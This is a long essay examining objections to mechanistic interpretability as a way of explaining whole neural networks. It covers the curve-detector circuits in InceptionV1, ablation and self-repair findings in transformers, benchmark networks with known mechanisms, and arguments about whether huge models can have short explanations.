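# Objections to Mechanistic Interpretability as a Way of Explaining Whole AI Systems

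## What a mechanistic explanation of a whole system would be

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network by identifying its internal parts, what each part does, and how the parts interact to produce the network's behaviour. Researchers usually study one behaviour or one small part of a network at a time, but some defenders of the field want a whole-system explanation. This is an account of a trained model's entire functional organisation, which would let people anticipate behaviour that nobody has yet observed. The philosophers Kästner and Crook argued for this aim in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) and proposed that researchers pursue it much as biologists study organisms. Critics doubt that anyone can achieve it, that the resulting explanations would be true, or that they would be worth the effort.

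### How a network computes, and what its makers know

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A photograph, for instance, enters as a list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The numbers pass through a series of layers, and each layer consists of neurons, the network's hidden units. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function. In many image networks this function just replaces negative sums with zero, so the neuron's output is

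$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the $x$ are the incoming numbers, the $w$ are the weights and $b$ is the bias. The output $a$ is the neuron's activation for that input. Suppose a neuron has positive weights on the left half of a small patch of pixels, equally large negative weights on the right half, and no bias. On an evenly lit patch the two halves cancel and the activation is zero. Where the left side is bright and the right side dark, the activation is high, so the neuron detects a vertical edge. That last statement is a functional description: it gives the job a part does. Neurons in the next layer take these activations as their own inputs, and so on up to the final layer, whose numbers are the network's answer.

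An automatic training procedure sets the network's weights. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the network's answers with the desired ones over a great many examples, and adjusts each weight a little in whichever direction reduces the error. As Kästner and Crook point out, engineers choose the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the connections, the measure of error and the training procedure, and they can read every weight afterwards. But training determines how the work is divided among the neurons, and a list of several million numbers doesn't show that division. An engineer can have the complete list and still not know which weights matter for telling a dog from a cat.

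### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most for a classification. The term has since broadened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of it. The narrow technical sense covers research that finds the causal mechanisms leading from a network's input through its intermediate states to its output. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever is produced by a particular community that grew largely out of AI safety research, and the broad cultural sense covers all AI interpretability.

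The dispute over whole-system explanation mostly concerns the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) connects this sense to an older idea from the philosophy of science, that a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce or maintain some phenomenon. On this view, an explanation has to identify parts that help cause a behaviour, not just parts whose activity correlates with it.

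Two common tools, probes and ablation, show the difference. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property, such as the grammatical role of a word. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property, but the model may not use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, in poorly designed experiments, many early probes even appeared to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Ablation is a causal test in which the researcher switches off a part of the model and observes what changes.

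Some researchers would tighten the definition further by requiring a complete causal path from input to output. Most early work in the field does not meet that standard. Even a complete path would explain only one behaviour, which is far less than the whole system.

### The proposal to study networks as organisms

Kästner and Crook start from what they see as a gap in explainable AI, the wider field that develops methods for making AI decisions intelligible. Its best-known tools explain individual decisions. LIME fits a simple linear model around one classification and reports which input features mattered most. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way, which is useful to someone whose loan application was rejected. Kästner and Crook accept these tools for the contexts they suit, but object that the field matches methods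 to contexts one by one, and that the results, however many there are, don't add up to knowledge of how the system works.

This requires separating three things that are easy to run together:

- A *local* explanation concerns one output, as LIME's do.
- A *global* explanation gives some information about the model as a whole. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average effect of one input feature on the output, counts as global.
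- A *holistic* explanation, Kästner and Crook's term for a whole-system explanation, captures the model's entire functional structure, typically in diagrams with accompanying text.

The plot in the second item is nowhere near the third. Kästner and Crook allow that an ideal global method could in principle give a holistic explanation, but they know of none that comes close.

They argue roughly as follows. Anyone who uses AI where failures are dangerous needs to know how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Testing alone can't provide this knowledge, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Explanations of single decisions can't provide it either, because they don't generalise. Knowing the system's functional organisation would, because that organisation generates the behaviour in new cases as well as old ones. So researchers should try to identify the functional organisation,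 at least where the stakes justify it.

The main illustration is CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with the text that accompanies them on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A local method could highlight the label as the cause of the error without explaining why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the error easy to explain and predict. This is a good example, though perhaps of something more modest than the proposal, since the researchers needed to understand only one kind of neuron and had nothing close to an explanation of the whole model.

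Kästner and Crook argue that sufficiently complex AI systems are best investigated the way biologists investigate organisms, and they borrow their methods from the life sciences. *Decomposition* breaks an overall capacity into simpler sub-functions. *Localisation* assigns each sub-function to the part of the system thought to carry it out. *Recomposition* rebuilds all or part of the system from the resulting account to test whether the account is sufficient. Throughout, researchers *intervene* by changing a part and checking whether the effects match their expectations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long review of the field, describes reverse engineering in a similar order, beginning with decomposition and ending with the validation of descriptions. Kästner and Crook consider research mechanistic less because it uses any one of these techniques than because it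 coordinates them over many rounds of hypothesis and test.

### The curve circuit in InceptionV1

They rely on a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier built to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the classifier, and Olah's group published the study as a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), proposed studying a network empirically, perhaps like an organism, and examining it neuron by neuron.

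Two terms used by Olah and colleagues, "feature" and "circuit", have become standard. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve. Olah and colleagues take each feature to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron. Many authors also use "feature" for the direction itself, an ambiguity that Williams and colleagues complain about. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

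In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) focused on ten neurons in layer 3b. They first generated images that excite each neuron as strongly as possible. The images were full of curves, with a different orientation for each neuron, which suggested a functional description of each neuron as a detector of curves at one orientation. Photographs from the training data supported this description but didn't rule out others. Many of the photographs that most excited one of the ten, neuron 379, showed clocks, so it could conceivably have been a clock detector.

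To rule such things out, the researchers drew their own stimuli. Plain synthetic curves at the right orientation raised the neurons' activation up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Curves with a wide range of radii worked, and filling them in or colouring them made little difference. The researchers also tested angles, in case the neurons responded to any shape that pointed the right way. An angle excited the neurons less than a curve did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation gradually faded as that of its neighbour in the family rose.

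"Detects curves" is a good but incomplete summary of what the neurons do. One of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. When each image was weighted by how strongly neuron 379 fired, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. The team attributes the rest to noise and labelling errors, including curves too subtle for a tired human eye. They also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

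So far the explanation covers what the neurons respond to. It becomes mechanistic when it shows how earlier layers produce that response. Following the weights back towards the input, the group found that the first layers contain detectors for small oriented edges. These combine into detectors for lines and for early, cruder curves, which feed the ten neurons in 3b. Between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the shape of a curve, so the later neuron fires when short pieces of curve line up one after another. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights to the later neuron and suppress it. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters (weights and biases), yet the group says the algorithm can be stated "in just a few English sentences". This is possible partly because the ten detectors are nearly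 rotated copies of one another, so an account of one largely explains all ten.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then carried out the recomposition in *Curve Circuits*. They set the weights of a small network by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and gave it and InceptionV1 the same synthetic curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-set neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did. Kästner and Crook count this as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed, which seems fair for the claim about shape. However, the copy did not reproduce the original's robustness to colour and texture, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the trained circuit has many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

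As an existence proof, then, the case is strong. Some learned structure in a real network does have a short, testable, causal explanation. How much of the network does it cover? The parameter counts that Szegedy and colleagues give for each layer add up to about 6.8 million, so the curve circuit accounts for less than 1 per cent of them. Kästner and Crook credit the Distill group with making the first five layers as a whole intelligible, and those layers hold roughly a tenth of the parameters. I[sic]

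That credit is generous, because the group sorted all 1,056 neurons in those layers into families but inspected many of them for only a few minutes. Studying the ten curve neurons had taken months, though the researchers had expected it to take a week.

Deeper in the network, studying neurons one at a time becomes harder because some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible relations. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones, a hypothesis called superposition. They had found a clean car detector in one layer, and the next layer spread its signal across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell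 cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the same five layers and found more curve detectors, none matching a single neuron, at orientations where the original family had gaps. Gorton presents these as examples from an early study, without a systematic test, but they show that the neuron-level account had missed parts of even the best-studied family in the model. Researchers still disagree about whether neurons or dictionary features are the right parts to describe.

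### The claimed benefits and the objections

Kästner and Crook expect that whole-system explanations could let experts predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations and control it by changing the responsible part. Both abilities would improve safety and help people comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires human overseers of high-risk systems to understand the systems' capacities and limits and to be able to intervene. Such explanations might also help scientists understand why networks predict protein structures and neural activity so well, which they currently know little about. Kästner and Crook decline to say in general how detailed an explanation must be to bring these benefits. The curve circuit doesn't settle the question, since nobody used it to make a system safer.

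They also answer six worries about their proposal:

1. Large models have too many parameters and too many nonlinear interactions for anyone to explain them mechanistically.
2. People may lack the concepts they would need to describe what a network represents and how it processes it.
3. Biology is a poor model to follow, because biologists do not yet understand how living systems work either.
4. Neural networks may not divide into components with different functional roles.
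5. Researchers cannot explain large systems as quickly as developers build them.
6. Even a successful explanation would not accurately predict how a system behaves in the social settings where people use it.

Kästner and Crook treat the first four as doubts about whether the research can succeed and the last two as doubts about whether success would be worth the effort. This division largely leaves out another doubt, that researchers might produce an explanation that looks successful but is false or holds only for the inputs they tested. Williams and colleagues include it by sorting criticisms of the field into those about its tractability, the soundness of its methods and the significance of its results. Applied to whole-system explanation, these are doubts that it can be done, that its results would be true or general, and that it is worth the effort. *Understanding AI from the Inside*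 (2026), a review of the field, raises all three, reporting that analyses scale poorly, that explanations are often incomplete and interventions may not transfer between models, and that a clear gap separates explanation from reliable control.

The objections call for different evidence. The curve circuit is evidence against the view that learned structure is unintelligible in principle, and the hand-built copy is evidence that the explanation of that circuit is largely true. Neither shows much about how much work such explanations take, except that explaining ten neurons took months.

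## Whether the comparison with biology misleads

Kästner and Crook want researchers to study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. Their case is partly an argument from analogy, which runs roughly like this:

1. Biologists have explained complex systems that nobody designed, by breaking them into parts and finding out what each part does.
2. Trained networks resemble those systems in the ways that matter, chiefly in having an internal organisation that nobody planned.
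3. So the same strategy should explain trained networks.

The first premise is true of a good deal of biology. Physiologists can explain how a heart pumps blood or how a nerve fibre carries a signal. But explaining a whole system requires more, and the organ most like a neural network is the brain. Kästner and Crook concede that many neuroscientists admit decades of effort have not produced a comprehensive mechanistic account of it. According to *A dynamical perspective*, a 2024 review of research on gene activity in single cells, biologists also lack a satisfying mechanistic account of many of the networks that control genes, and modelling entire networks explicitly may not be feasible.

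The worm *C. elegans* is weaker evidence against mechanistic interpretability than it looks. In 1986, biologists in Cambridge published a nearly complete map of the connections among its 302 neurons, but decades later nobody could predict the worm's behaviour from the map. In 2023, a team at Princeton stimulated the neurons one at a time and found that signals often spread differently from what would be expected from the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the mapped connections. However, the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, whereas an engineer can read the exact strength of every connection in a trained network.

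### The radio and the microprocessor

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, argued that biologists are held back less by how little they know than by how they work. Lazebnik studied programmed cell death and had noticed that the more facts the field gathered, the less anyone seemed to understand the process. More than 23,000 publications on one protein, p53, had only made its function more mysterious.

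Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would buy many working radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory would discover that the radio needs a long metal object, and another that it needs a graphite object instead (presumably these are aerials for two wavebands). The laboratories would disagree until somebody found the switch that determines which object matters. The finished catalogue would help if a part had visibly burnt out, but not if several adjustable parts were slightly out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections would show it.

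Lazebnik thinks an engineer could fix the radio because engineers share an exact, quantitative notation, which lets them recognise familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in the diagram of an unfamiliar device. His letter satirises a style of research and isn't evidence. It doesn't count against mechanistic explanation itself, since the radio can be explained mechanistically. Interpretability researchers already have the exact quantities, but they mostly lack the engineer's stock of known modules.

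Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a real version of the thought experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its roughly 3,500 transistors and all their connections, and written a simulator accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and studied the chip with the standard tools of neuroscience.

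They knew in advance what a good answer would look like, since computer science undergraduates learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

In the lesion study, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game, so it would be a mistake to call any of the 186 a Donkey Kong transistor. Each helps to carry out some simple operation, such as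 addition, and its importance for one game is unlikely to carry over to others.

The other analyses went much the same way:

| Analysis | What it turned up | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types, such as ones that store a state | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that seem strongly tuned to brightness | The examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
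| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | Some true influences, but in Pitfall none from the accumulator (which holds results) to the registers | The accumulator does influence the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but neither explains how the chip processes information |

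Jonas and Kording partly blame their experiments for the methods' failure to find a design that students can learn. A game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so the effect of a lesion reveals little about any one of them. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also started without a hypothesis, whereas someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one, and they did not look for hierarchy. They describe their use of the tools as naive and warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains, but see little reason to think the tools work better on brains.

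The study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 avoided several of these mistakes because the researchers tested a specific hypothesis with images that isolated one function. They also built a copy of the detectors by hand, which comes close to meeting a standard that Jonas and Kording mention, that people understand a part once they can describe it well enough to replace it with a synthetic one. But the curve detectors were a favourable case, because pictures alone had suggested what the neurons do.

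### Functions without a history of selection

Another difficulty for the claim that networks resemble organisms in the ways that matter is that the two come about differently. Evolution works on populations in which some variants leave more descendants than others, whereas gradient descent, the standard training procedure, usually works on a single network.

"Function" may not mean the same thing in a neural network as it does in biology. Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because animals have hearts as a result of pumping blood having helped their ancestors survive. A curve detector in a neural network has no ancestors. Training favoured weights that reduced the error, but it adjusted them all together, so some of the parts a researcher picks out may not have been useful on their own.

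Mechanistic interpretability can use a less demanding notion of function. Kästner and Crook count a component as functionally relevant if it serves to achieve some specific function within the system, and researchers can investigate that without asking where the component came from. Physiologists often do the same. But without that history, interpretability researchers lose one way of distinguishing a component's function from its side effects, so they have to rely more on interventions, especially ablation.

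### Why removing a part can mislead

Most of the relevant experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of ordinary neurons. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the scores. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a component contributes directly to a given score. If they ablate the component, they would expect the score to fall by at least that amount.

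McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing a layer's contribution to a model's answer often lowers the answer's score by much less than the size of that contribution. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred answer, and some late blocks of neurons, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the loss.

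*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of compensation can hide the workings of a circuit. The language model GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads help to write the name. Ablating all three shifts the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations. Testing only the main heads would therefore badly underestimate their importance, and testing a backup head alone might make it look irrelevant.

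Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual parts in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. They instead remove the main heads first and then see which other heads become more important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method identifies the eight backups with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that looks only at the intact model. It works only if the main heads are already known.

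Self-repair also occurs when models process ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in models of several families and sizes. The models compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but incompletely and very unevenly. For the same head, the compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation came from a routine step that rescales the running total. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, and the rescaling then amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that a single mechanism explains self-repair.

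When a researcher silences one part of a model, other parts can seem to repair the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "repair" is the wrong word. On this account, the compensating parts oppose the main part all the time, lowering a score whenever the main part raises it. When the main part is silenced, they stop lowering the score, which looks like repair.

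Deletion can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on after damage, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the main part's signal by degrees. They express the contribution of a downstream part to the right answer as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal that belongs to the opposite answer. The term "own" is what the part contributes regardless of the main part, and $\gamma$ is the fixed strength of the coupling, which is negative for a counterweight. A backup that switched on only after damage would give a flat line followed by a rise. Across four models that had to judge statements true or false, 68 of 81 downstream parts had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the responses at values in between fairly well.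 In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach behaved as counterweights.

The main task was narrow, and the researchers had selected parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But if the account is right, the biological vocabulary misled people here by suggesting a response to injury when there was only an existing balance between parts.

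McGrath and colleagues had asked what benefit self-repair could bring, given that a model in use never loses a layer. One existing guess was that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off, but their model had trained without it. They conjectured that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would make robustness useful at that stage. The counterweight account also changes the question, to why parts of a network oppose one another.

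Some opposition between layers is visible without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of the seven model families examined, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just added. The pattern develops during training. It is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the compensation there, but it creates a similar problem for anyone who infers a layer's job from its output, because the next layer may remove some of that output.

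### What full access to a network adds

Brains also compensate for damage, but their compensation is harder to study because a brain changes as it recovers. A network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so a researcher can put the part back, run the same input again and compare every activation. This is one example of the main reply to pessimism drawn from neuroscience, that networks are far easier to experiment on than brains.

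Kästner and Crook give three reasons for "cautious optimism". Developers know a network's architecture, training data and weights completely. They can carry out any experiment they can think of, with arbitrary precision, and observe all its consequences. They can also build systems that are easier to study, for instance by keeping operations linear where that does little harm to performance. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) similarly argues that networks are closed, deterministic, human-made systems, so they should be much easier to understand than organisms, and that biologists are not daunted by their task.

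The microprocessor is a problem for this reply because it was closed, deterministic and human-made too. Jonas and Kording knew its complete wiring, could record every transistor and could disable any of them, but still did not recover its design. A trained network is also not quite human-made in the sense Potts needs, since nobody chose how the computation would be divided among its parts.

Full access lets interpretability researchers run the better experiments that Jonas and Kording wished for. Researchers can write inputs that isolate one operation, which Jonas and Kording could not do, and can replace an activation with its value on another input instead of just destroying a part. They can also design future systems to be more legible, but that does not explain the ones already in use.

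### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

Jonas and Kording recommended that scientists first try their methods on complex systems that people already understand. Lindner and colleagues made this possible for transformers with *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The program is the correct explanation of the network, so researchers can check whether a method finds it.

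Compiled networks are rather unnatural, however. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they contain no superposition. A method could do well on them and fail on a network that had learned its weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore built *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 transformers trained to follow known circuits, which came mostly from compiled programs. During training, they ran the network on two inputs, copied the activation of one part from the second run into the first, and made the matching substitution in the known circuit. They penalised the network if its output differed from the circuit's. They also substituted activations in parts outside the circuit and penalised any departure from the correct output. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

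Gupta and colleagues then compared five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these models. ACDC, which removes connections that make little difference to the output, clearly beat a rival that selects whole components. An earlier comparison on other models had left it unclear which of the two was better. A faster method that estimates the effect of each connection did badly, but a refined version was a strong competitor to ACDC.

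This is a better result than Jonas and Kording got, since some of the tools find a known mechanism and the test shows which ones fail to. But the conditions were easy. The collection's version of the Mary-and-John task runs on a transformer with six layers of four heads each. Each model performs only one task, which leaves too few features for superposition to appear. The training also discourages compensation, because a backup that masked the effect of a substitution would make the network's output differ from the circuit's.

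Jonas and Kording also asked for more than finding the right components. They regarded knowing where a function is located as only the earliest step towards understanding. A later benchmark, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), tests whether AI agents can explain circuits in the InterpBench models once someone has located them. The original program again provides the right answer. Ordinary trained networks have no such program to check explanations against, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as an open question, as of November 2026, whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all.

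### Weather, psychology and emergence

Critics also argue by analogy. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. They conclude that researchers should likewise start from the higher-level properties of AI systems and work downwards.

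The comparison with weather is weaker than it first appears. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because molecules of the same kind are interchangeable, so averages such as temperature and pressure preserve most of what a forecast needs. Neurons in a network are not interchangeable, because training gives them different weights, and averaging over them could discard what a researcher needs. Modern forecasts also rely on mechanism, since they come from physical equations that describe how air, heat and moisture move between neighbouring regions. These equations describe the weather at an intermediate level, and mechanistic interpretability also aims at an intermediate level of description. Kästner and Crook explicitly deny that an explanation has to go down to single parameters.

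Psychology is a closer comparison, but an odd example of success. Psychologists work from behaviour partly because they can't read or reset the neurons of the people they study. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves observe that experts can't fully work out another person's inner monologue. If the poor state of neuroscience is a reason to expect little from mechanistic interpretability, the limits of psychology should lower expectations for the alternative too.

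The argument from emergence is that a complex system has properties its components lack, so the organisation of the components matters more than the individual components. Its proponents point out that models often keep their overall behaviour when someone removes entire layers. But mechanistic explanation is also about organisation, so this is not yet an objection to it. Work on self-repair also offers a more specific reading of the evidence. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the behaviour survives because of eight particular attention heads, which researchers have identified and can switch off.

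None of this makes the top-down approach a bad one. The critics' favoured version, representation engineering, studies patterns of activity across many neurons, and Kästner and Crook would count it as mechanistic interpretability in their broad sense. The comparison with weather gives researchers a good reason to look for a level at which simple regularities appear, and the comparison with biology gives them a good reason to combine decomposition with interventions and to distrust conclusions drawn from a single lesion. Researchers can use such analogies to help choose methods, but not to predict whether those methods will work on large networks, because that depends on how the networks are organised, which the research is still trying to find out.

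## Whether a huge network can have an explanation short enough to understand

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from sheer size. They think mechanistic interpretability asks for two things that conflict, a detailed description of a huge model and a description short enough for a person to grasp. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A leading model's abilities reside in its weights, which fill terabytes.
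2. An explanation has to fit in a human mind, ideally in short-term memory, so it can't be much longer than a paragraph, or about a kilobyte.
3. If a kilobyte of text captured what the model does, people could probably build a far smaller and more efficient model that does the same.
4. Nobody can shrink these models that far. (The essay leaves this step implicit.)
5. So no explanation is both faithful to the model and short enough to grasp.

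The essay hedges most of these steps and calls the conclusion only likely. It supports them with a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about classifiers that look for pedestrians in images. Hinton said that if there were simple rules for the task, people would have solved it long ago. The essay also points out that people can rarely explain their own decisions. A driver who picks one parking space over the next may have responded to countless small factors without being able to name any. Potts describes a more general worry, that faithful explanations necessarily grow with the system until they are useless.

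The first premise is well supported. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. Whether the other premises hold depends on what counts as a short explanation and what counts as a faithful one.

### Description length

The description length of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. An object is incompressible if no program much shorter than the object produces it. Most long strings of bits are incompressible because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one string in $2^k$ can be produced by a program more than $k$ bits shorter than the string. For example, fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

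A network's weights are not a random string, though, because training selected them for a purpose. An explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the weights. If someone reorders the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, the file changes but every answer stays the same. The more relevant quantity is the length of the shortest description $g$ of the function $f$ that the network computes, given how much error $\varepsilon$ the reader will put up with:

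$$L(\varepsilon) = \min\{\text{length}(g) : g \text{ differs from } f \text{ on at most a fraction } \varepsilon \text{ of inputs}\}$$

$L(0)$ is the length of an exact description. As the allowed error grows, $L$ can only fall or stay level, and the compression argument is that it falls too slowly to help.

On this definition, the third premise is close to a truism, since an explanation precise enough to run on a computer is already a small model. But many good explanations aren't that precise. The account of InceptionV1's curve detectors takes a few English sentences, but the researchers had to fill in actual weights to build a working copy. The fourth premise is harder to establish. No general procedure computes the length of the shortest description, so failing to find a short one after a long search doesn't show that none exists.

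Addition modulo 113, for example, means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 50 and 80 make 17. The full table of answers has 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or 11 kilobytes, yet one line of code generates all of it. If someone changes 128 entries at random, about 1 per cent of the table, an exact description needs the line of code plus a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 14 bits for its position and 7 for its new value, so the list takes about 2,600 bits, or a third of a kilobyte. If 1 per cent error is acceptable, the line of code is enough without the list.

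If every entry were random, tolerating 1 per cent error would shorten the description by only about 2 per cent. So allowing some error helps a great deal when a rule covers most cases, and hardly at all when there is no rule. (Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the exceptions are often where the danger lies, which is a separate complaint about incomplete explanations.)

### The network that learned modular addition

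Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained a network that computes this same table. It is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The layer sizes imply roughly 227,000 weights. At four bytes each, these take up about 900 kilobytes, about 80 times the size of the table of answers. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, and it eventually got almost all the others right too.

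The network turns addition into rotation. It uses a few frequencies, each of which sets how far a hand moves round a dial for every unit counted:

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}, \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

For $k = 14$, one unit is a turn of 44.6 degrees. Given 50 and 80, the network proceeds as follows:

1. The first set of weights converts each number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, which together fix the position of the hand. The number 50 lands at 70.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees.
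2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two positions by the school formula for the cosine of a sum, which multiplies the two cosines and subtracts the product of the two sines, and by its counterpart for the sine. Here the cosine comes to $0.34 \times 0.85 - 0.94 \times (-0.53) \approx 0.79$. The result is the position for the sum, 398.2 degrees, which is the same as 38.2.
3. For every candidate answer $c$, the last weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This is largest when the candidate sits at the same position as the sum. The number 17 is also at 38.2 degrees, so it gets the maximum score of 1.
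4. The network adds up the scores from all five frequencies.

Without the last step, a wrong answer would often score almost as high as the right one. At $k = 14$, the wrong answer 25 is eight turns of 44.6 degrees from the right answer, 17. That is almost a full circle, so 25 scores 0.998 and 17 scores 1. The other frequencies separate the two. If all five frequencies counted equally, 17 would score 5 in total and 25 would score about 1.4.

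Several checks support this account. A sum of such cosines reproduces 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those neurons with their formulas, the error rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not fall. Removing the key frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else cut the error by 70 per cent, which suggests that the explanation leaves out mostly noise.

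This result doesn't contradict the third premise, since a far smaller model (one line of code) would do the same job. But it shows that nothing absurd follows from that. A network can be much bigger than it needs to be and still work in a way that people can write down, so the size of the file is a poor guide to the length of the explanation. Language models are also larger than necessary. Li cites an estimate that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on a common test. That tenfold reduction is still far smaller than the billionfold reduction from a terabyte to a kilobyte.

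Hinton's remark has a similar gap, because a rule nobody has found may still be short. Nobody designed the network to add by trigonometry, and its method became obvious only after someone looked. But Hinton is probably right that no paragraph-long rule exists for recognizing pedestrians, given how many people looked for one. The curve detectors suggest that a long rule for a whole task can have parts that short rules can describe.

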